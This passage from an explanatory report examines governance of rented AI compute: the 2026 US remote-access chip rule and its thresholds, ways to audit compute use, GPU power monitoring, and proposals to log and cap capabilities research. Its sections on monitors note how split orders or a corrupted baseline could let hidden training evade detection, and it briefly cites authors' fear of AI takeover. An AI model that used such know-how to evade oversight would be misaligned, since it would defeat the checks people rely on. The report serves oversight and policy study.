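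Even a customer with no Chinese owners may be working for a Chinese client. The operator therefore asks what the customer will train, who will log in and who will receive the finished model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to rewrite existing contracts to get this information, and that their customers may have to do the same with their own clients. The operator should also check that the size of the order fits the stated use. For example, a customer fine-tuning a small model for a hotel chain doesn't need 1,024 H100s for three months, so such an order would not match the customer's answers.

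Next, the operator adds the requested chips to the capacity it already provides to restricted companies and compares the total with the legal threshold. It can then accept the order, offer fewer chips, apply for a licence or refuse. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre won't share the results of its customer checks, its chip supplier is presumed to know that the use is prohibited. An operator that doesn't check its customers may therefore be unable to buy more chips.

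Finally, the operator records what it checked, which documents it saw, who made the decision and why. It repeats the checks if the customer changes owners, orders more chips, adds users or takes on a new client. Suppose a Shanghai company buys the Singapore customer on day 30. The chips and training code stay the same, but the operator now needs a US licence to provide the remaining 60 days of access. Power and network measurements wouldn't reveal the purchase, so the contract should require the customer to report it.

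### What the November 2026 rule requires

Most of these questions follow from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. The rule took effect immediately, although BIS is accepting comments until January 2027. BIS has said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue it.

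The rule's main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's capacity. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney count 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

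The rule treats "linked data centers" as one if their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between its own linked buildings. The linked sites could be in different countries.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the new rule treats a data centre's failure to provide enough information about its customer checks as a red flag, and a supplier that ships without resolving it is presumed to have knowledge. Knowledge can also concern a customer's customer. The rule's preamble covers a data centre that serves an unrestricted company if that company trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides models to a Chinese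 company. The last category is so broad that it could include a French developer that trains a model in Malaysia and licenses it to a Shanghai bank. It is unclear how much of the developer's compute would then count towards the threshold.

The duties continue after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. Whoever possesses the hardware then needs the licence, including an operator that had no part in importing it. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this and tell it to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to a guide to the rule in the National Law Review (2026). Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt from section 744.24.

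Data centres that already provided "significant" compute to restricted companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Applying within that period isn't enough. BIS's regulations give the government up to 90 days to decide most applications or refer them to the President, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting when the period ended. The provision doesn't define "significant", though WilmerHale think BIS means the 12 million threshold.

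The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose. Systems that include generative models don't qualify, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A Chinese video app could therefore train the software that orders its feed on 5,000 H100s without a licence, but it would lose the exemption if its engineers used the same machines to train a chatbot, a change the operator would probably not notice on bare metal.

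A separate rule requires a licence for all shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for transfers within those countries, however the recipient will use the chips. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will leave these countries for banned users. The Malaysian operator would therefore need a licence to receive new H100s even if all its customers were Malaysian. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the transaction appears in monthly reports to BIS that name the parties and list the product, its TPP and the quantity. Katten describe the reporting as the recipients' duty, but WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assign it to the supplier.

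Law firms also disagree about the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight list it as a sixth country with a new licence requirement and an exception for preapproved entities. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names only five countries in the rule's summary and background section, and the other firms' accounts match. The UAE did not need to be added because it belongs to a separate country group, D:4, for which BIS has required licences since 2023. Morrison Foerster explain that the new rule restores the requirements for that group. The UAE is therefore best understood as subject to the older requirement, even if preapproved buyers there receive special terms. A supplier without such approval needs a licence on either reading.

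### Working out the threshold

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750.

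| What restricted companies rent | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 94 servers with eight H100s each | 11.9 million | No |
| 95 such servers | 12.03 million | Yes |
| The example cluster of 1,024 H100s | 16.2 million | Yes |
| 512 H100s at each of two linked sites | 16.2 million | Yes |
| 512 H100s from each of two unconnected providers | 8.1 million each | No |

The threshold limits capacity but not total use, so if the example developer were Chinese, it could rent 757 H100s instead of 1,024 and do the same amount of training in about 122 days instead of 90. The operator would lose about $17,600 a day in rent on the other 267 chips, at $2.74 per GPU-hour, until it found another customer for them. Many operators would probably prefer that loss to applying for a licence they might not get.

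The rule does not make clear whether an operator has to add together the compute it supplies to separate customers. Suppose three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s. Each uses 4.7 million TPP, but together they use 14.2 million. The text supports both readings, because the summary refers to compute supplied to "companies" while the background section refers to compute for "an entity". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds no clear answer. Until BIS provides one, a cautious operator would add up the compute, which means it also has to check who owns its small customers.

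The best-known overseas rental was nearly eight times the threshold. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had obtained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the chips in 32 racks of 72. At roughly 40,000 TPP each, the chips total about 92 million TPP.

If Indosat bought those racks today, its supplier would need a licence both because Indonesia is one of the five countries and because of the intended customer. If the rental is still running, Indosat needs a licence by 17 February to continue it.

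### How US policy reached this point

BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips. According to the article, smugglers probably took some of these chips to China, but much of the demand came from data centres that sold computing time to Chinese customers.

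The Commerce Department first tried to deal with this through cloud providers. In January 2024 it proposed requiring US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and keep records of customers' names, addresses, payment methods and the IP addresses they logged in from. The proposal also included the duty Lu analysed, to report large training runs. Commerce never finalised the proposal. It would have covered US providers' foreign customers wherever the machines were, including in the United States, but not an independent foreign provider such as Indosat.

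In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which took the opposite approach and required licences for chip exports worldwide. It gave 18 allied countries easier access and capped the computing power that many others could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS warned in a policy statement that cloud providers that trained AI models for Chinese companies could be contributing to weapons or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The November 2026 rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale notes that under the Diffusion Rule, a low-volume order could be more than twice the new threshold without needing a licence. But that allowance applied to the chips a company received, while the new threshold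 applies only to capacity that restricted companies use.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased one of the government's limits on sales to China. It began to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers, and the Chinese recipient must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. The H100 is also below both limits, so a Chinese developer that wants 1,024 of them needs case-by-case approval whether it buys them for Shanghai or rents them in Malaysia. If it rents them, the operator can later cut off its access.

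In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on cloud access. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* treated the vote as a threat to Chinese companies' plans for computing abroad. The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it does so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Whether BIS may control rented compute

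BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale contrasts that advice with the new rule and adds that BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act. If BIS already had the power to control rented compute, it would have had much less reason to ask Congress for that power.

BIS's best argument is that it is controlling what happens to hardware. Its regulations count a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, and an exported H100 remains subject to US rules after delivery. This reasoning works well for new shipments, because BIS can refuse to let a chip go to a data centre that will serve a prohibited customer, just as it can refuse to let a machine tool go to a weapons factory. The reasoning is weaker when an operator received its chips years ago,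 with no condition on whom it could serve, and has since done nothing more than accept a Chinese tenant. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

A court may never settle the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the statute under which companies usually challenge federal rules, so a challenger would need a less common legal argument. Foreign operators also depend on BIS for future chip shipments, so they have a strong reason to obey a rule they consider unlawful.

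BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. An older section, 744.23, requires a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Holland & Knight report that BIS says this was never limited to shipments addressed to such companies. According to BIS, it also covers chips that a Chinese company bought through someone else, and chips in data centres where a Chinese company was the only remote user or used more than half of the total compute. BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

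BIS gave companies little reason to read "for an entity" as covering a data centre built for one Chinese client, though the phrase could reasonably describe one. The National Law Review points out that BIS's October 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented compute. The May 2025 policy statement also counts against BIS's claim. It described training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, which would have been odd if such training were already forbidden for any purpose.

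If BIS is right, operators have to apply two tests, one for how much computing power a customer rents and one for its share of the data centre. A Chinese company that rents 400 of the 600 H100s in a small data centre uses only 6.3 million TPP but two-thirds of the capacity, so the chips could need a licence under the older section. If it rents 1,024 of 10,000, it uses about a tenth of the capacity and only the new threshold applies. BIS could also argue that Indosat's supplier needed a licence in 2025 if INF Tech was the main user of the Jakarta data centre.

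### Which governments can reach a cluster

A government may have power over a cluster because the machines are on its territory, because the operator is one of its companies, or because the chips contain its technology. In the example, Malaysia has power through its territory and the United States through the chips. If an American company ran the data centre, the United States would also have power through the operator. China has none of these powers if the Singapore company rents from a Malaysian operator, though it can give orders to the parent company in Shanghai.

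A government's most direct power over compute is over its own territory, where officials can enter the building, seize machines or have the electricity cut off. But few governments have much compute within their borders. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins surveyed where the largest cloud companies offered GPUs. They found that some countries had chips suitable for training, others had chips better suited to running finished models, and many had no public cloud GPUs at all. A government in the last group can make rules for its own developers, but when they train abroad, the cloud cluster is outside the territory where its officials can inspect it.

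Countries that host data centres can set their own controls. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. In November 2026, its trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could use these records to spot an operator that had imported 1,024 H100s but drew too little power to run them, which might mean the chips had gone elsewhere. The measures don't restrict who may rent the machines, which Malaysia currently leaves to the US government.

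The US government's power depends mostly on the origin of the chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, an advanced chip made abroad with US technology is subject to US export controls, even inside a foreign-made server. The rule covers Nvidia's products wherever they go. In 2025, BIS warned that using Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei also risked breaking US rules, though this would be harder to enforce inside China.

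The new rule leaves a gap for data centres in the United States. It covers exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within them, and BIS describes its targets as "overseas data centers". Sending chips from an American warehouse to a data centre in Texas is not an export, so Section 744.24 doesn't appear to stop the Texas operator from renting 1,024 H100s to a Chinese developer, although sanctions and other restrictions may. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the operator to identify the developer.

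### Whether rented access is easier to control

The main argument for regulating rented compute is that a government can restrict it more selectively than chip exports. Once a chip is in Shanghai, its owner can use it for anything for as long as it works. A rental licence could allow a Chinese university to use 1,000 H100s for six months of weather research, and the provider could end access if ownership or use changed. The rent also goes to a company outside China, and the chips stay where China can't seize them.

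How selective the controls can be depends on what the provider can check. The provider would have to trust the university about the weather research or inspect its code. It can establish the facts needed to apply the 12 million threshold, but for the recommender system exemption it relies mainly on the customer's word.

The checks cost little relative to a large order. If lawyers charged $50,000 to investigate the example developer, that would be less than 1% of its $6.1 million rent. The same work would be far too expensive for a student who wants eight GPUs for a weekend. A sensible scheme would require full checks only for orders above a certain size and a short declaration of ownership for the rest. The rule doesn't clearly permit this, because many small Chinese customers might together exceed the threshold.

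Customers also lose some privacy. The operator has to keep ownership charts and may need to know who a developer is building models for, which competitors would want to know. Some of the information goes on to the chip supplier, which must be able to show BIS how the data centre screens its customers. An operator could share less by passing on only the results of its checks and keeping the documents itself, provided BIS accepts that as "sufficient information". Monitoring the code or training data would intrude much more on customers' privacy and, at least in the United States, could require a warrant.

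Lost business is a more serious cost for data centres in Southeast Asia that expected Chinese tenants. The GPU shortage makes it easier to replace them, for example with American buyers, but the loss would grow if rents fell. Chinese developers may also rent from providers that use Huawei chips, which would help Huawei compete with Nvidia. Supporters of the rule can reply that these developers would then be training on weaker hardware, which is part of the rule's purpose.

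Customers who split their orders are the hardest problem. A Chinese developer that rents 512 H100s from each of two unconnected providers stays below the threshold at both. If the developer joins the two clusters for one training run, they might count as linked data centres, but a provider that doesn't know about the connection has no reason to apply for a licence. The slow link between the sites would hamper a conventional run, but it would matter much less if the developer ran two separate projects or used a method like INTELLECT-1's, in which the sites exchange data infrequently.

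Someone would have to compare both providers' records to catch this. BIS could require all foreign data centres with American chips to report any customer that rents more than, say, 4 million TPP, or about 250 H100s. It would then see both halves of the order if the developer used the same name for each or BIS could trace both names to the same parent. But BIS would also learn about the computing of thousands of companies that have nothing to do with China. A developer could also stay out of the reports by renting its 1,024 chips from a dozen providers, about 85 from each.

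## Measuring and auditing what the compute was used for

The US export rule limits how many chips a restricted company can rent at once, whatever the company does with them. Other rules depend on how much computation was used to train a model, or on whether the chips were used for training at all. To apply those rules, officials need measurements from the machines, and someone has to check that the measurements have not been falsified.

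### Counting the operations in a training run

The usual estimate of a training run's size multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

The peak is the chip's rated speed for the number format in use, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the developer's software achieves. Active seconds exclude time when the job was stopped, for instance after a hardware fault. Each of the 1,024 H100s in the example cluster can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation and without interruptions, the cluster performs about 3.15 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. It would need about 286 days to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

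Utilisation and number format change the result a great deal:

| Number format | Utilisation | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 2.4 × 10^24 | 381 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 3.15 × 10^24 | 286 |
| 16-bit | 50% | 3.9 × 10^24 | 229 |
| 8-bit | 30% | 4.7 × 10^24 | 190 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 6.3 × 10^24 | 143 |

The developer pays the same daily rent in every row, yet it could cross the EU threshold in less than five months or in more than a year. The provider's bill doesn't show which row applies.

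An auditor can check the developer's compute figure against the model's size and the amount of training data, instead of counting chips. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 3.15 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer reported a model of that size but rented three times the GPU-hours needed to train it, the auditor should ask what else ran on the machines. The extra hours may have gone to failed runs and small experiments, which are legitimate uses.

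A limit on capacity and a limit on total FLOP apply to different customers. Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia for a week. That is about 13 times the export rule's capacity threshold, but at 40% utilisation the chips perform only 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25. Another company rents 757 H100s, just below the export threshold. If it keeps training the same model at the same utilisation, it reaches the EU threshold after about 386 days.

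Capacity is the more practical measure for a chip supplier, because the supplier has to decide before delivery and the order shows the number of chips. Total FLOP is a better measure for a rule about the finished model, but nobody knows the total until training ends. A regulator who wants to act earlier has to rely on the developer's forecast.

Training FLOP are also a rough guide to what a model can do. By one estimate, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, only slightly more than the example run, and it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for its o1 model. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe several ways to get more out of a model without retraining it. Users can let it compute for longer before it answers, connect it to better software tools or give it access to restricted data.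 Using one technique for longer computation, a Qwen model with four billion parameters performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A regulator who counts only training FLOP would miss these gains, so records of the compute used to run a model for users matter too. Goemans and colleagues still want rules based on a model's own capabilities, but would add rules for the systems, companies and cloud services around it.

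### Telling training from serving

Someone who has only a provider's records must infer from them what kind of job the customer ran. Pretraining and serving usually leave different traces:

| Record | Pretraining | Serving a model to users |
|---|---|---|
| Chip activity | Steady for weeks | Rises and falls with demand |
| Traffic between servers | Regular exchanges across the whole cluster | Mostly within the small group of chips that holds one copy of the model |
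| Traffic to the internet | Little | A constant stream of requests and answers |
| Storage | Large saved copies at intervals | Mostly reads the model when the service starts |

Reinforcement learning combines features of both columns.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably recognise large-scale pretraining, but they treated resistance to evasion as an open problem. They also observed that neither the EU's planned AI Act nor the US executive order of the time came with practical ways to detect violations, such as random spot checks.

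Two tests in 2026, which Kimpson (2026) summarises in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, support their optimism about honest customers. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current a GPU drew, and their software told training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own activity readings on nine types of GPU and reached 98%. Detection mostly stayed high when the researchers disguised the training, but one kind of disguise cut it to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's test and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. An additional check brought Gargiulo and Kulp's figure back to at least 98%.

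Even software that is 97% accurate would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are undeclared training, and the software classifies 97% of each kind of job correctly. It would flag 97 of the 100 undeclared training jobs but also 297 of the others, so about three out of four alarms would be false. A provider could use such a tool to choose which customers to question, but it would be a poor basis for cutting anyone off.

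### Auditing a provider's records

IAPS, whose paper on verifying chip exports appeared in August and September 2026, proposes "compute provisioning audits", in which someone checks how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied to its customers. The paper covers only methods that BIS, chip exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. It rates them as follows:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access it requires |
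|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Compute provisioning audits | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Location checks by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

"Novel" here means that nobody yet uses the method to enforce export controls, although the technology or the legal framework for it exists. The first two methods in the table are the only ones in the paper that check what customers do with chips, and neither has a high effectiveness rating. Officials can determine where a chip is much more reliably than what it is doing.

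For the example cluster, an auditor could compare four records that the operator normally keeps for its own purposes. The allocation log lists the servers the operator assigned to the customer. The invoices show how many GPU-hours the customer paid for. The usage measurements show how busy the machines were, and the inventory shows which chips the operator owns. For 90 days' exclusive use of 1,024 chips, the log and the invoices should both total 2,211,840 GPU-hours. The 128 servers would use at most about 2,800 megawatt-hours of electricity in that time.

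If the invoices covered only 750 chips, the auditor would have to find out why the customer had access to 274 more. The operator might have supplied more than it declared, or given the customer free capacity to make up for an earlier fault. An operator that wanted to hide an oversized rental would have to keep all its records consistent, which is harder than falsifying a single form, but even accurate records wouldn't show what the customer trained.

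An audit of one provider also misses customers that split their orders among several providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, concludes that providers could probably detect jobs that a developer had split or modified to avoid regulation. An auditor that worked for many providers could pool their records, match customers by their ultimate parent company, and report only those whose combined capacity exceeded the threshold. The providers would not have to show one another their customer lists.

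It is unclear who would do this work. IAPS points out that BIS is short of staff and modern technology, and doubts that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the agency for 2027 would fully solve the problem. IAPS suggests that BIS could accredit private auditors, but no such system exists yet. If the provider chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would also have a reason to keep a good client happy.

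Inspectors should check that servers run, as well as reading their serial numbers, because the serial numbers on record can be copied onto fakes. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment as IAPS describes it, the scheme replaced servers that had already left with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors also need an up-to-date inventory, which BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require. Only data centres in a special preapproval programme have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

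### Monitoring the current a GPU draws

An inspector who doesn't trust the operator's records can measure the chips directly. Kimpson attached a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its current at about 200,000 readings a second. The GPU ran a language model with 168 million parameters, roughly one four-hundredth the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. The test assumed that all training was prohibited and that the operator had declared the GPU would only serve this model or stand idle.

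The method relies on recordings of the declared work, which consists of idling, reading users' prompts, and generating answers. Reading and generating load the chip differently. Software divides the recordings into five-second windows and describes the pattern in each with 25 features. It learns from these what declared work looks like, without any examples of training, then scores each new window by how much it differs from the declared work. Kimpson used separate recordings to set a threshold that only 5% of declared windows would exceed. In continuous monitoring, a new window starts every second, and three high scores among five consecutive windows set off an alarm.

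The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. On the test day it also found all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had hidden within declared serving, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. A quarter of them began while an alarm was already on. Kimpson counted these as found, but the median delay excludes them.

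The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time. It gave no false alarms in the half-hour when the GPU was answering users, but that is too little data to rule out a rate as high as six an hour during such use.

Even the observed rate would be too high for a large cluster. If each of the example's 1,024 GPUs gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 2,800 a day. Ignoring alarms on single chips and looking for simultaneous alarms on many might solve the problem, because a large training run uses hundreds of chips together. But Kimpson didn't test jobs that ran on several GPUs or probes that measured more than one.

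The method also depends on a trustworthy baseline. The inspector has to record the declared work on the operator's own chip, where the operator controls the software. Kimpson found that a flawed recording can cause either false alarms or missed training. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU stood idle, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to classify training as normal. It would then miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work, so it would appear to work correctly.

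Inspectors can guard against this by watching the operator make the recording, and by regularly running some training themselves to check whether the monitor detects it. In one test, a monitor that missed all 188 hidden episodes also flagged only 0.17% of the windows of undisguised training, so a single trial run would have exposed it. Such a trial isn't always enough, because Kimpson also found a corrupted baseline with which the monitor still caught undisguised training but missed a hidden run.

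Inspectors also need to spread the baseline recordings over several days, because a short baseline from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary serving on other days.

The alternative is to train a classifier on labelled examples of both training and permitted work, as Gargiulo and Kulp did. In Kimpson's test, such a classifier did almost as well as Kimpson's own approach when it was trained on data from the same GPU. Two classifiers trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did much worse. One flagged every window in which the GPU was reading users' prompts, and the other completely missed one of the hidden training runs. An inspector therefore can't yet train a classifier in a laboratory and expect it to work in someone else's data centre. Kimpson's approach avoids that problem, but inspectors have to visit the site and record every kind of work the operator declares, which would be a long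 list for a company that serves dozens of models.

An alarm shows only that the GPU did something the operator had not declared. Kimpson's monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the GPU ran synthetic test loads that had nothing to do with AI. Kimpson compares the alarms to anomalies under nuclear safeguards, where a discrepancy starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. For example, the operator might have changed its software and forgotten to update the declaration.

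Power monitoring would probably help little with the example run, because the developer has permission to train. Kimpson did not test whether the current reveals which data a model learns from, and there is little reason to expect it would. The method is much better suited to checking a ban on all training. When OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, outsiders had to take the company's word. If probes and trustworthy baselines had already been in place, inspectors might have been able to check that chips assigned to serving were not also training. Before anyone relies on this method, researchers need to test it on many GPUs and against an operator who adapts to the monitor, neither of which Kimpson attempted.

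### Logging every job and capping research

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that AI companies should regularly report what they use their compute for and let outside auditors verify the reports. He sees this as the first step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying the point at which AI reaches a given level of capability. To prove it has slowed down, a company has to account for all its compute, so the auditors would have to check that the compute they can see is divided among uses as reported and that the company has no compute they can't see.

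A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how such a system might work. Like Lifland, Dean and Larsen published through the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

Under the plan, the company first logs every job in a database. For a research job, the entry lists the person responsible, the type of GPU, the GPU-hours, and the code and data. It also links to any AI agent that started the job and to any further jobs that the job launched, so that the company can trace work that no person submitted. For a job that serves customers, the entry records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will train on the output. It also includes the conversation text unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

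The company then converts the hours on its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs by purpose, partly with AI and partly by hand. "Capabilities" research includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It covers training better models, preparing data for them, testing new algorithms and running the company's own AI agents to do any of this work. The company separately estimates how much of its compute was idle.

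The results go into a public report, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The report also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capabilities research. Projects that used more compute are more likely to be sampled. If the company had misclassified 10% of this compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If it had misclassified only 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. In either case, a reader would still have to recognise from the description that the project was misclassified.

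Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the report in the safety framework that California's law already requires them to publish. They would later move it to their financial disclosures or another channel with real liability, where a false figure could cost the company much more.

The final part of the plan is a cap. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with an imaginary company that moves most of its research compute to other uses:

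| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer output used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Under a 20% cap, a company would need at least 5,120 H100s to run the example job as part of its capabilities research, and with only that many, it would have no compute left under the cap for other experiments. Under a 66% cap, it would need at least 1,552.

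In a blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most of the research. They call the estimate rough and say they aren't very confident in any single detail of the proposal. They also think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they say governments should use the time to agree on stronger rules.

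### Whether such a cap would work

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic reporting system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. This is an estimate for a system that has only been proposed, so it deserves much less confidence than a measured error rate.

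How serious a 6% error would be depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, almost a third more than the cap allows. For a company with 100,000 H100s, the extra 6% would be 6,000 chips, enough to do nearly six runs the size of the example at once. If it means 6% of the reported share, the true figure would be at most 21.2%, which hardly matters. Either error would be small compared with a fall from 66% to 20%.

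Auditors could more easily check a developer that rents its chips, because they could compare its logs with the cloud provider's invoices. Google owns its TPUs and runs its own data centres, so an outsider would have to count the chips or rely on purchase and electricity records. Companies could also have research done on someone else's machines, which Dean and Larsen list among the loopholes that worry them most. They want each report to state that the company hasn't done this.

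Capabilities research is also hard to define. A team that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes a better product. Dean and Larsen's definition counts this as capabilities research, so a cap could also restrict some safety research. They acknowledge that there are many borderline cases, but think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use compute from the other categories to make large gains in capability. This is a reasonable answer for an auditor who wants to catch evasion, but it doesn't help a safety team whose project is classified as capabilities research.

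A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute also allows more research compute as the company grows. If total compute doubled every year, 20% of it would exceed 66% of the original total after about 21 months. A regulator could lower the percentage over time or set the cap in GPU-hours. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute that companies use for internal research. A fixed cap would avoid this growth, but a company could exceed it by buying more chips for its customers and quietly using some of them for research, so auditors would still need the full logs.

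Some simpler rules would be easier to check. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, begins with a temporary pause in which companies might have to use all their compute to run existing models. Nobody would then need to decide whether a training job counted as capabilities research. Kimpson's method would also be most useful for this kind of rule. However, the rule would stop all training, including training that makes models safer.

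Lifland argues for limiting research as well as large training runs. If a government delays only the runs, a company's researchers keep finding better algorithms during the delay. Once the government allows training again, the company can apply all of these at once, and progress may jump. A competitor could also steal the unused methods. The argument depends on how many of these discoveries researchers can make with small experiments, but it explains why Dean and Larsen would limit all capabilities research.

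ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that limits on compute would shrink the American lead over China but probably not eliminate it. Many people object to slowing down American companies because they think China would take the lead. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Each step in capability requires several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. For example, if each step took ten times as much, a cut from 66% to 20% would set a company back about half a step. Chinese developers would also have fewer new American models to learn from.

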